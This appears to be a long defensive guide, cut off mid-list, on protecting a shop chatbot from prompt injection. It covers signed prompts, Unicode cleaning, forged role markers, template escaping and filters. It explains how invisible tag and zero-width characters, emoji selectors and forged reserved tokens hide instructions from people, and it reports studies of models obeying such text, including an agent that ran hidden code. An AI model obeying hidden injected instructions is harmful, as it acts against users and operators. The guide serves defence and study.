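The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* recommends keeping a chatbot's system prompt under version control, which records every change. The shop can then require a second developer to approve each change before it goes live. xAI's experience suggests that a review process is not enough if someone can bypass it, so only the release system should be able to write to the live store, and it should accept only approved changes. Developers should also save each change as a new version and never edit version 12 in place. `handle_chat` will then keep using the approved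 text until someone approves a change to the version number in its code.

A hash lets the server check for itself that the text is the approved one. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint under a modern function such as SHA-256. When the developers approve version 12, they record its hash in the server's code. The server then checks the template each time it loads it:

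```python
template = prompts.load("support", version=12)
if sha256(template.text) != APPROVED_HASHES["support", 12]:
    alert_staff("Support prompt 12 has changed")
    raise PromptChanged()
```

If the shop kept the approved hash in the same database as the prompt, an attacker could replace both. To avoid this, the release system signs each approved prompt with a private key, and the server checks the signature with a public key, which can't create signatures. An HMAC tag would be weaker because a server that can check a tag can also make one. The signature should cover the prompt's name and version number as well as its text. Otherwise an attacker could replace the current prompt with an older one that still has a valid signature, such as a version from before the shop banned refunds.

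ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires an audit trail that covers prompts and recommends a log of changes to system prompts. A useful log records who made each change, when they made it, and the text before and after. The standard also requires developers to publish hashes for model components they share with others, but that requirement doesn't specifically mention prompts.

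CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because whether there is a trail depends on whether the operator has switched on the database's audit log. With a complete log, McKinsey could establish whether anyone had altered Lilli's prompts in the years before CodeWall found the flaw. The accounts whose activity the log records must not be able to change it, or an attacker could use one to erase the evidence. For critical systems with compliance requirements, the UK government recommends storage that nobody can overwrite. If the shop also records the prompt's version and hash with every reply, it can find the customers who received answers generated with an altered prompt.

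People rarely read logs until something goes wrong, so the shop also needs an alert. A program can compare the live prompt with the approved one every minute and notify the staff of any difference. Such an alert could have reached xAI's staff soon after 3:15 a.m., without anyone having to notice strange answers on X. It would also catch a subtle change, such as a slight preference for one supplier, that people reading individual answers might miss. The staff can then restore the last approved version. ETSI recommends that operators be able to return to a known good state in this way.

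Memories need different protection because they are meant to change. An assistant can show the user each new memory and ask for approval before saving it, but a user who gets many requests may approve them without reading them. The assistant can also record where each memory came from, so the user can delete everything saved from a particular website. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

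An organisation that uses Claude Code can put its rules in an instruction file in a system folder, where an agent without administrator rights normally can't edit it. The organisation can also choose the `managed-only` setting, which makes Claude Code ignore project, local and user instruction files when it starts. This stops text planted in those files from loading automatically, but developers also lose the instructions they wrote for each project.

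## What can be cleaned out of the input character by character?

A locked prompt store protects the shop's own text, but `handle_chat` still has to add customers' messages and reviews to the prompt. The server can clean these with rules that look only at characters and formatting. These rules can completely block some ways of hiding instructions, such as writing them in letters that a model can read but a person can't see. Careless rules, however, damage ordinary Persian and Hindi text, fractions and flag emoji.

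### Six steps in order

Suppose the shop's review form lets customers use bold type, so each review arrives as HTML, along with a product code and a rating.

The server first checks the encoding, the scheme that turns bytes into characters. Nearly all web text uses UTF-8, so the server can reject anything that isn't valid UTF-8. Otherwise, two programs might interpret the same bytes differently, and the cleaning code would inspect different text from what the model receives.

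A length limit comes next because it keeps the remaining steps fast and the prompt cheap. The developer has to decide whether to count bytes, code points (the numbers Unicode assigns to characters) or characters as users perceive them. The Unicode Consortium points out that one perceived character may take several code points. The flag of Wales, for example, has seven code points and takes up 28 bytes in UTF-8. No sensible limit prevents prompt injection, since the adaptive attacks on SecAlign needed only a few dozen extra tokens.

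The server then validates the structured fields. The product code must be on the shop's list, and the rating must be a whole number from 1 to 5, so users can't send the model a sentence through either field. A name needs a looser rule, because allowing only the 26 English letters would reject José and O'Brien.

Next, the server extracts the visible text from the HTML. It should do this before cleaning individual characters because any character can be written as a code in HTML. For example, `&#8203;` is the code for a zero-width space, which is invisible. If the server removed invisible characters first, it would miss this code, and the extraction would then turn it into an invisible character.

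The server can now normalise the text by choosing one form for each character that can be stored in several ways. The é in "café", for example, may be a single code point or an e followed by a separate accent. The usual form, called NFC, combines them where possible.

Finally, the server removes control and invisible characters. Removing a character can leave a letter next to its accent, so the server repeats normalisation and removal until nothing changes.

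The table follows a harmless review through all six steps. Square brackets stand for characters that are invisible or hard to print.

| Step | Text of the review afterwards |
|---|---|
| Received as bytes | `3C 70 3E 4F 75 72 20 63 61 66 65 CC 81 …` |
| Check the encoding | `<p>Our cafe[accent] in Wales [Welsh flag] loves this ket&#8203;tle.</p><p style="display:none">draft 2</p>` |
| Check the length | The same, since its 94 code points are below the shop's limit of 2,000 |
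| Check the other fields | The same, since the product code and the rating are valid |
| Extract visible text | `Our cafe[accent] in Wales [Welsh flag] loves this ket[zero-width space]tle.` |
| Normalise | `Our café in Wales [Welsh flag] loves this ket[zero-width space]tle.` |
| Remove invisible characters | `Our café in Wales [Welsh flag] loves this kettle.` |

### Characters that people can't see

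People see the shapes a font draws, while a model receives tokens that software makes from the code points. Some code points have no shape of their own and only affect the text around them. If a program doesn't support one of these, the Unicode Consortium recommends that it display nothing.

The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes 97 tag characters, originally meant for labelling the language of a text. Nearly all of them correspond to an ordinary letter, digit or punctuation mark, so they can spell out whole sentences. According to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*, the researcher Riley Goodside showed in January 2024 that such a sentence can work as a prompt injection. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that almost no font draws tag characters, but several leading models handle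 them as ordinary text.

Removing only tag characters is not enough. In *Sneaky Bits*, on his security blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger demonstrated that two invisible characters can encode any text if one stands for 0 and the other for 1. Many characters could be used this way, since 130 of the 235 control and format characters tested in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file.

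Invisible characters can also hide a visible word from a filter. Microsoft (2026) found a phishing campaign that put an invisible tag character inside words such as "funding" so that filters would miss them. At its peak, the campaign sent 2.37 million such messages in a day. None of the messages Microsoft sampled contained hidden instructions for an AI, and other protections caught over 99% of them. Microsoft's advice is to "normalize before you match", which for the shop means cleaning a review before any filter inspects it.

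Text-direction controls set the direction in which text is displayed, which helps when someone mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English. But the model receives the characters in their stored order, so a moderator could approve a sentence whose words reach the model in a different order.

The server can't simply delete all these characters, because each kind has a proper use:

| Characters | Proper use | What the server can keep |
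|---|---|---|
| Control codes | Tabs and line breaks | Tabs and line breaks |
| Zero-width space | Marking where a line may break in Thai, Khmer and other scripts written without spaces | Single ones between letters of those scripts |
| Joiner and non-joiner | Persian, several Indian scripts, combined emoji | Single ones in those positions |
| Tag characters | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales | Those three complete sequences |
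| Text-direction controls | Mixing scripts that run in opposite directions | None in the model's copy, all in the copy for display |
| Variation selectors | Choosing the style of an emoji or the form of a Chinese or Mongolian character | One after a character, if the pair is on Unicode's published lists |

### What careless cleaning breaks

In Persian, a non-joiner keeps two letters from connecting where they normally would. In Hindi and other Indian languages, joiners and non-joiners select particular consonant forms. The Unicode Consortium warns that "blind filtering" of these characters can erase distinctions that matter to the reader. The damage is more visible in emoji. The emoji for a woman cook consists of a woman, a joiner and a frying pan, and without the joiner it splits into two separate emoji.

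Microsoft's first filter flagged every message that contained a tag character, so it kept catching legitimate messages with the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. The sample code in AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* deletes all tag characters, and AWS acknowledges that the model will receive a plain black flag in place of these emoji.

AWS also explains why deleting tag characters in a single pass can fail. Java stores each tag character as two halves. If an attacker places one pair of halves inside another, deleting the inner pair joins the outer halves into a new tag character. AWS's code therefore repeats the deletion, as StruQ's filter does, and deletes any stray halves.

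However, AWS's Java code tests only the last 16 bits of each code point when it looks for stray surrogates, so it also deletes 2,048 rare Chinese characters whose last 16 bits match those of a surrogate. Testing the whole code point would avoid this.

Normalisation can also damage text. NFKC, a stronger form than NFC, also replaces superscripts, fractions and full-width letters with plainer equivalents. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) states that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It turns 2⁵ into 25, and it would change a kettle's capacity in a review from 1½ litres to 11⁄2 litres, which a model could read as five and a half.

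NFKC leaves program code unchanged if it contains only unaccented English letters, digits and common symbols. But if a customer of a coding assistant pastes in a line that replaces ² with ^2, NFKC turns the ² into 2, so the line now replaces every 2 with ^2.

NFKC is still useful for fields with a small set of allowed characters. A Japanese customer may type the rating as a full-width 5, and NFKC converts it to an ordinary 5 before the server checks it. For free text, the server can search for particular words in a temporary NFKC copy, then give the model the NFC version. It should keep the original review for display on the website. Moderators also need to see the cleaned version, since that is the text the model receives.

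### Text hidden by formatting

HTML can hide ordinary letters by marking a paragraph as not displayed, colouring it the same as the background, shrinking it or placing it beyond the edge of the screen. PDF files can hide text in similar ways, and software that extracts their text normally ignores how it looks.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes testing this by giving Claude and Codex a five-question algebra quiz as a PDF and asking each to prepare an answer sheet. One version had a sixth problem in its text that did not appear on the page. Both assistants recognised that something was odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The hidden text only added to what the assistants took to be their task, and contained no command to override anything.

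People have also hidden text in documents where more is at stake. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes white, three-point text in a US court filing and hidden prompts in research papers. *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (Masnick, 2026) reports that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid more prompts after being caught. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that one side in a case could use hidden text to give instructions to a court's AI tool without the judge seeing them.

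The shop's server can delete HTML comments and any element marked as hidden, but this misses white text on a white background. A more thorough method is to render the document as an image and extract the text with character recognition. Microsoft's email filter can do this. It costs more, and the recognition makes mistakes.

Deleting everything invisible also removes legitimate text. Many web pages hide product specifications until the visitor clicks a heading, and image descriptions for blind visitors never appear on the screen. A scanned PDF often stores its recognised text in an invisible layer behind the page images, so removing that layer leaves no text to search. For reviews, the shop can avoid most of these problems by accepting no styling and only a few HTML tags, such as bold and paragraph tags.

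### Do models follow invisible text?

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often five models from 2024 and 2025 followed invisible instructions. Each model received a trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Graves wrote the instruction either in tag characters or in zero-width characters representing zeros and ones. Some runs gave the model a tool for running Python code, and some included a hint in the system prompt about the hidden text. The table averages the results over both encodings and all hint levels.

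| Model | Followed the hidden instruction without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helped because models could write a short program to decode the characters. The hints mattered as much. With no hint, models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and at most 11% with it. With both a hint and the tool, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%.

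Graves points out that someone who only writes a document can't put a hint in the system prompt, so the high rates mainly show what models can decode. But an attacker can put a hint in the document itself. Rehberger found in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* that a short visible phrase before the hidden text made the attack more reliable. Readers wouldn't see the hidden instruction, though a careful one might wonder about the phrase.

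### How the vendors responded

AI companies disagree about who should remove invisible text. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be the only major provider that removed invisible tag characters before they reached its models. Rehberger understood that Anthropic did not plan to remove them, which left the job to developers who build on Claude.

Some of those developers acted quickly. Sourcegraph began cleaning the input to its coding agent Amp soon after Rehberger reported the problem in June 2025. Amazon fixed its coding assistant Q Developer in about a month, without publishing a security notice. Windsurf, another maker of coding software, acknowledged the report but answered no further questions until Rehberger began publishing, according to Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*. Windsurf then started work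 on a fix.

Google had known about the problem for longer, having accepted Rehberger's report about Gemini as a valid bug in February 2024. Yet Gemini followed invisible instructions more often after version 2.5 came out in 2025. Rehberger's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, on Embrace The Red, describes how Google's coding agent Jules copied hidden instructions from a public bug report, added a function that nobody had visibly asked for, and ran the code. Rehberger knew of no fix when the post appeared that August.

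The security company FireTail also reported invisible text to Google, including text in calendar invitations, which vict0ni describes in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*. Google dismissed this as social engineering and left users to protect themselves, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025). That argument is weak here because users can't be wary of text they can't see.

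BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that FireTail found Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek vulnerable, but not ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. This seems to contradict Rehberger's results for Claude, but the same model can behave differently in different products because each may clean its input in its own way. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reports that in February 2026 Rehberger found Claude Code had begun to detect and refuse invisible instructions in skills, while the claude.ai website had not.

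A fix for one kind of character may not cover another. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) describes hiding text in an emoji with variation selectors, a technique that worked on Gemini and Grok but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's model. So a shop should clean its own input whichever model it uses. It can then test the result with garak, an open-source tool that tests for tag characters and variation selectors (garak, *Ascii Smuggling*).

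### What removal guarantees

If the server deletes every zero-width space from a review just before adding the review to the prompt, none can reach the model through that review. This holds for any model and any attacker, regardless of the number of attempts.

The guarantee applies only to text that passes through the cleaning code. Invisible instructions in a tool's output or an installed skill would still reach the model, so the server should clean every part of the prompt that comes from outside. Graves suggests filtering in the tokeniser, the software that turns text into tokens, because everything the model receives passes through it.

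Exceptions for legitimate text also weaken the guarantee. If the server keeps single non-joiners in Persian, an attacker could still encode a message by including or omitting them between letters. But at eight positions per hidden letter, a 40-letter instruction would need 320 positions, and Graves's results suggest that models rarely decode such patterns without a hint.

Character rules don't control the meaning of the text that remains. An attacker can write an instruction in base64 or spread its letters through a paragraph, then ask the model to decode or reassemble it. Every character is visible, but a moderator may not realise what they spell. The review containing an instruction for the shop's chatbot to alert the staff to an emergency uses no such trick, and it passes all six steps unchanged.

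## Does escaping the slots of a template protect the prompt?

All six cleaning steps leave angle brackets, hash signs and colons in place because reviewers have legitimate uses for them. Models' chat formats use the same characters in role delimiters, the markers that separate one turn from the next. A reviewer who types such a marker may be able to end the review early and begin what looks like a new message from the shop. Web developers prevent this by escaping, and many template engines escape every slot value automatically. In a prompt, the protection depends on which characters the markers contain and on whether an ordinary program or the model interprets the markers.

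### Markers that users can type

*Control Tokens*, in Mistral AI's documentation, describes how the company changed its markers. The first format put a word in square brackets before and after each user message. The tokeniser processed these markers as ordinary text, probably as three tokens each, so a user who typed the same characters produced the same kind of tokens as a genuine marker.

Mistral's later formats use a reserved token for each marker. The software puts the token's number straight into the sequence, so the tokeniser never handles the marker as text. Users can still type the marker's word in square brackets, but the tokeniser turns it into ordinary tokens.

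Other software writes out the whole prompt as one text, markers included, and tokenises it afterwards. The tokeniser then replaces the characters of any marker with the reserved token, even in the middle of a customer's message. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, an opening marker typed by a customer could become token 200006, as if the server had started a new message. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the resulting security flaws "equivalent to SQL injection attacks".

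The comparison is a close one, because an operator who controls the tokeniser can prevent this completely. The server tokenises the customer's text separately, in a mode that can't produce reserved tokens:

```python
tokens = (
    encode_with_markers(text_before_review)
    + encode_as_plain_text(review)
    + encode_with_markers(text_after_review)
)
```

The server has to tokenise the three texts separately and then join the tokens. If it joined the texts first, a marker typed in the review would become a reserved token again.

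Libraries differ in their defaults. OpenAI's tokeniser library, tiktoken, stops with an error if the text contains a marker, according to a copy of its source code hosted by the genetics project GeneNetwork. Its `encode_ordinary` function instead treats the marker as plain text, which is better for a coding assistant's customer who has a good reason to paste one into a question about chat formats. Developers can also change how the main function handles markers. According to the code of MaxText, a library for training models, an empty `disallowed_special` setting turns them into plain text, while setting `allowed_special` to "all" turns them into reserved tokens.

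By default, Hugging Face's library converts a special-token marker in the text into the reserved token. *Utilities for Tokenizers* describes an option, `split_special_tokens`, that changes this. When the option is on, a three-character start-of-text marker becomes three ordinary tokens.

### How much a reserved token adds to an attack

The two encodings look identical in a log, so an operator may not know which one the model receives. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on open models in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. They confirmed that vLLM 0.11.0, a common program for running such models, turns markers typed in user messages and tool results into reserved tokens.

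Zhan and colleagues' main test used 400 cases in which a tool result contained an instruction to call a harmful tool. Forged markers closed the tool result, opened a system message containing the instruction, and then opened a user message. They ran each case once with the markers as reserved tokens and once with the same characters as ordinary tokens. They also tried the instruction with role names in plain words instead of markers. The table shows how often the model called the harmful tool.

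| Model | Markers as reserved tokens | Same markers as ordinary tokens | Role names in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might have affected the models. To check this, Zhan and colleagues kept the reserved tokens and split ordinary words to add the same number of tokens. The success rate changed by less than two percentage points, so the extra length doesn't explain the drop.

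Qwen3-8B was the exception, apparently because it reasons in writing before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched the reasoning off, the success rate of the attack with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while that of the attack with reserved tokens rose slightly. They suggest that a reserved token directly signals that a new turn has begun. Without one, the model has to infer the new turn from the characters, and reasoning gives it the chance to do so.

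Hugging Face's option covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares as special, and many configurations don't declare the markers that surround tool results. Zhan and colleagues found this gap in 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. In a forged block built only from such markers, the reserved tokens still gave the attacker an advantage of 9 to 20 percentage points. The shop's reviews reach the model as tool results, so an operator who relied on the option alone could leave the markers around those reviews open to forgery.

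The team's remedy is a second copy of the tokeniser without the step that detects markers. The operator uses this copy for all outside text. Unlike StruQ's filter, it deletes nothing, so the original text can always be recovered from the tokens. Developers who call the tokeniser's inner algorithm directly as a shortcut lose leading spaces and get nothing back for an emoji. They could easily miss this fault, because the shortcut works on the plain English characters of the markers they would test it with.

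Attackers can still look for substitutes when reserved tokens are blocked. Zhan and colleagues searched 115 to 133 alternative spellings for each model, and the best brought the attack's success rate to within 2 to 12 percentage points of the rate without the defence. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 98% without the defence. On three of the four models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose embedding is close to the marker's. So the operator can guarantee that no typed text becomes a genuine marker, but the model may still respond to a good imitation.

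### HTML escaping in 5,760 trials

Developers who use a hosted model never touch its tokeniser. They may, however, build their prompts with a template engine such as Handlebars, which offers two ways of writing a slot:

```handlebars
Summarise this review: {{review}}
Summarise this review: {{{review}}}
```

Handlebars escapes values in double braces and inserts values in triple braces unchanged. The escaping is meant for web pages, so it replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets and quotation marks, with codes such as `&lt;`. It doesn't change square brackets, colons or hash signs.

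Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, measured how escaping a template's slots affects a prompt. The study covers seven families of delimiter: Markdown headings, the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:", XML-style tags, the markers of Llama 2, Llama 3 and ChatML (an OpenAI chat format), and a control with no markers. Each family had its own prompt template and an attack that forged a new turn with the same kind of marker.

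Rashidi wrote 16 scenarios for eight kinds of application, including customer support, code review and translation. In each, the developer's instructions contained a secret and a rule never to reveal it, and the attacker controlled the text in one slot. The attacker tried either to hijack the model, making it abandon its task and output a particular string, or to exfiltrate the secret. Rashidi ran every combination three times on each of four models, with and without escaping, and added runs with no attack. The 5,760 trials cost $1.63. Neither the string nor the secret ever appeared in the runs without an attack.

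The table shows the hijacks of GPT-4o mini. The second column only counts the markers that escaping leaves unchanged, which doesn't require running a model.

| Delimiter family | Markers that survive escaping | Hijacked without escaping | Hijacked with escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Human and Assistant labels | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
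| Llama 2 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |

Escaping broke every marker made with angle brackets but left the Markdown headings and the Human and Assistant labels unchanged. Llama 2 uses both angle and square brackets, so a third of its markers survived. Hijacks fell sharply for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but didn't fall where escaping changed nothing.

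Breaking the markers often didn't stop the hijack, though. Three-quarters of the hijacks with XML-style tags still worked after escaping had turned every tag into codes. A bare instruction with no markers succeeded about nine times in ten. Rashidi changed the template and the attack together, so we can't tell from the table whether a bare instruction, which an attacker would certainly try, would work as well in a prompt that uses Llama 3 markers.

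The other models differed more from each other than from their own results without escaping:

| Model | Hijack, unescaped | Hijack, escaped | Secret revealed, unescaped | Secret revealed, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the hijack results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini show a drop that is unlikely to be chance. Most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop came from the Llama 2 family, where the rate fell from 88% to 52%. Nearly all the model's other rates were so close to 100% that removing the markers made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wasn't hijacked in either mode, so its results don't show whether escaping helps. GPT-4.1 mini was much easier to hijack than the older GPT-4o mini, so newer models weren't always safer.

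Rashidi sent each finished prompt as a single user message, with the developer's rules inside it. The rules had no system role to give them more weight than the attack, which probably raised the success rates. The markers also reached the models as text, not as reserved tokens. Rashidi expects escaping to help more on a server that turns typed markers into reserved tokens, and Zhan and colleagues' results support this.

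The models were also small, and most were old by 2026. Each prompt was run three times at a setting that removes most of the randomness from replies, so the 48 trials behind each percentage in the GPT-4o mini table are closer to 16 independent ones. This makes the figures for single families rough, but the count of surviving markers is exact.

Escaping changes text that some applications need intact, so Rashidi's recommendation to leave it on because it is "free and harmless" is too generous for them. Nothing reverses the escaping in a flattened prompt, so a coding assistant would receive `&lt;` in place of every less-than sign. The trials recorded only whether the attacks worked, not whether the escape codes made the models' ordinary answers worse.

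### Escaping for a program that parses the prompt

Escaping is far more dependable when an ordinary program reads the structure. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's library for building applications on language models, lets a developer write a whole conversation as one template, with XML tags that give each message its role. The library parses these tags and sends the model separate messages. A customer could once type a closing tag followed by a new system message, and the parser would treat both as the developer's.

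Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) describes the fix. The library now HTML-encodes every value before inserting it into a slot, parses the prompt into messages, and then decodes each message's text. Forged tags therefore remain ordinary characters in the customer's own message. Legitimate text also comes out unchanged, including the apostrophe in O'Brien. Rashidi describes Semantic Kernel as flattening Handlebars templates into one string, but its parser separates the messages again if the template contains message tags. The study's percentages therefore apply to templates without message tags.

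The decoding also restores the angle brackets of any model-specific marker that the customer typed. If the message then goes to a model on the shop's own vLLM server, the tokeniser can turn that marker into a reserved token. XML escaping protects only the boundaries that the XML parser reads, so the tokeniser needs separate protection.

Developers can also switch the encoding off, for one variable or for everything, with the `AllowUnsafeContent` setting. This is sometimes necessary because some templates deliberately insert a whole system message through a slot. The library can't reliably encode the values inside lists and objects, so since August 2025 developers have had to encode those values themselves (Microsoft, 2025). A shop that passes a review as an object with a name, a rating and a text would have to encode each field that a customer can write.

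HTML codes also don't cover every template language. For Liquid templates, Semantic Kernel's developers first planned to replace every colon in the input as well, then chose a different process. Rashidi found the same gap with the Human and Assistant labels.

### When user text becomes the template

A mistake with templates can do more than mislead the model. Engines such as Jinja2, which is common in Python programs, evaluate expressions while they fill in a template, and a carefully written expression can reach functions that run commands on the server. It makes all the difference whether the customer's text arrives as a value or as part of the template:

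```python
Template("Summarise this review: {{ review }}").render(review=text)
Template("Summarise this review: " + text).render()
```

In the top line, the engine parses the developer's template and then inserts the review, much as a database handles a parameterised query. Any template code in the review stays plain text. In the bottom line, the review is already part of the template when the engine parses it, so the engine runs any template code in the review. This flaw is called server-side template injection. That code runs before the model receives anything, so no defence in the model can stop it.

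LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many model providers, had a flaw of this kind in a feature for testing prompts. According to GitHub's *GHSA-XQMJ-J6MV-4862* (2026), the feature accepted a template from the user and rendered it with no restrictions. Anyone with a valid key for the LiteLLM server could run code on it and possibly read the passwords and provider keys it held. NIST's *CVE-2026-42203 Detail* lists a severity of 8.6 out of 10. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw by rendering templates in a sandbox, which blocks the parts of the language the attack relies on. Operators who couldn't update could block access to the feature.

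LangChain, another popular library for building applications on models, needed more than one fix. *CVE-2025-65106* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let attackers use template syntax to access the internals of Python objects. The flaw affected applications that accepted whole templates from untrusted users, not those that only accepted values for slots. LangChain fixed it in November 2025. CIRCL's *CWE-1336* records another flaw, published the following April, that left the library's checks on templates in Python's simple built-in format incomplete.

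Template code can also come from the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe an application that passed the model's reply to Jinja2 as a template. An attacker could ask the model to write template code, and the server would run it. The shop should therefore treat the chatbot's earlier replies as values too when it fills a template.

Most shops have no reason to accept templates from customers. A product for prompt developers may have to, and it can use an engine that only replaces named slots, or a sandboxed engine on a machine that holds no secrets. The shop should also sandbox its own templates, because if its server compiles whatever the prompt store contains, someone who can rewrite a stored prompt may also be able to run code on that server.

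### Separate messages, random delimiters and JSON

A developer who wants to keep a review apart from the instructions has four main options:

| Remedy | What ordinary code guarantees | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate API messages | The review can't change its own role or add a message to the request | Giving each role the right weight |
| Blocking reserved tokens in data | The review contains no genuine marker | Ignoring imitations |
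| A random delimiter for each request | The reviewer can't know the delimiter in advance | Treating everything inside it as data |
| JSON | The review can't end its own field early | Reading the field as data |

Separate messages are the natural choice with a hosted model, and `handle_chat` already uses them. The request has one field for the role and another for the text, and the provider's server parses both before the model runs. The provider then determines what happens to a marker typed in the text. A team that runs an open model itself also has to block reserved tokens.

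Random delimiters help when several pieces of outside text share one message, such as five reviews of the same kettle. The server generates a new string for each request, places it before and after every review, and explains it in the system prompt. As with the random markers in datamarking, a reviewer has no realistic chance of guessing the string, and a customer who persuades the chatbot to repeat it can't use it in the next request. Nothing in the review needs escaping, so the developer doesn't have to decide which characters are dangerous.

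No program enforces the delimiter, however. Near-copies of delimiters worked against the undefended models in the StruQ tests, so a reviewer may not need the exact delimiter. Microsoft (2025) uses spotlighting, the family of techniques that includes delimiters, as only one of several defences, along with hardened system prompts and tools that detect attacks.

JSON gives the model named fields, which suits a review that comes with a rating and a product code. The server should produce it with a JSON library rather than by pasting text between quotation marks. The library escapes quotation marks and line breaks, so a forged Markdown heading no longer starts on a new line. But JSON leaves hash signs and colons unchanged, and many libraries, including Python's, leave angle brackets unchanged too. A forged Human label would still be readable inside the field, and a typed marker could still become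 a reserved token if the tokeniser allowed it.

The shop can combine these options by putting the reviews in JSON, sending them under the tool role and, if it runs the model itself, encoding them with the tokeniser that ignores markers.

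## Can a filter or a second model remove malicious instructions?

Even if an application passes a review as JSON under the tool role and blocks every marker, the review can still contain a plain sentence telling the shop's chatbot to alert staff to an emergency. Stricter character rules don't solve this. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that removing a broad range of characters made attacks less successful but damaged the web addresses and file paths that ordinary tasks need. Developers have therefore tried filters that check the meaning of a text.

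### Lists of forbidden phrases

The simplest filter is a deny-list, which blocks any text containing a phrase known from earlier attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns that an attacker can always rephrase. A deny-list would miss the emergency review, which contains no stock phrase, and would block an honest review that tells other buyers to ignore previous instructions about descaling. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for trained filters, includes a fixed list of patterns only as a lower bound for comparison.

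Trained filters can depend on stock phrases too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, put Prompt Guard 2, a small filter from Meta, in front of GPT-4o. When the malicious requests included an order to ignore all previous instructions, the filter cut the attack success rate from 38.6% to 0.1%. Without that order, the same requests succeeded 33.8% of the time with the filter and 34.4% with no filter.

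A deny-list takes almost no computation to run and catches old attacks copied word for word. The shop can use one, preferably sending any review that matches to a moderator instead of deleting it.

### Rejecting a text or deleting part of it

Prompt Guard 2 is a detector. A detector scores a text and rejects all of it if the score is above a threshold. A sanitiser deletes only the part that looks malicious and passes on the rest.

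The difference matters most for long documents. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, give the example of a 50-page financial report with one injected sentence. Even a perfect detector would leave the user without the report. The shop loses less by rejecting one review, because the chatbot can usually answer from the others. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) favours detection because sanitising can take a lot of computing and damage a text's meaning, but it notes that many detectors reject too much harmless text.

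Some detectors are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Others ask a general-purpose model whether a text contains a malicious instruction. A detector called DataSentinel gives the text to a model trained to be easily misled, along with an order to repeat a code. If the text contains an instruction, the model usually follows that instead of repeating the code, so a missing code indicates an attack.

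Detectors struggle when the attack is a tiny part of a long text. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, tested three detectors on documents of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. DataSentinel and AttentionTracker flagged every clean document. Prompt Guard flagged none of them but missed between 50% and 99% of the attacks, depending on the type of document.

### PISanitizer: finding the words a model obeys

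PISanitizer, the tool that Geng and colleagues built, skips the question of whether a document is malicious. It orders a small model to do whatever the document says, then measures which words the model responds to. It needs no training and works as follows:

1. The small model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes the document with this order and produces a single token. The software never uses that token as an answer, so it doesn't matter that the model is obeying an attacker.
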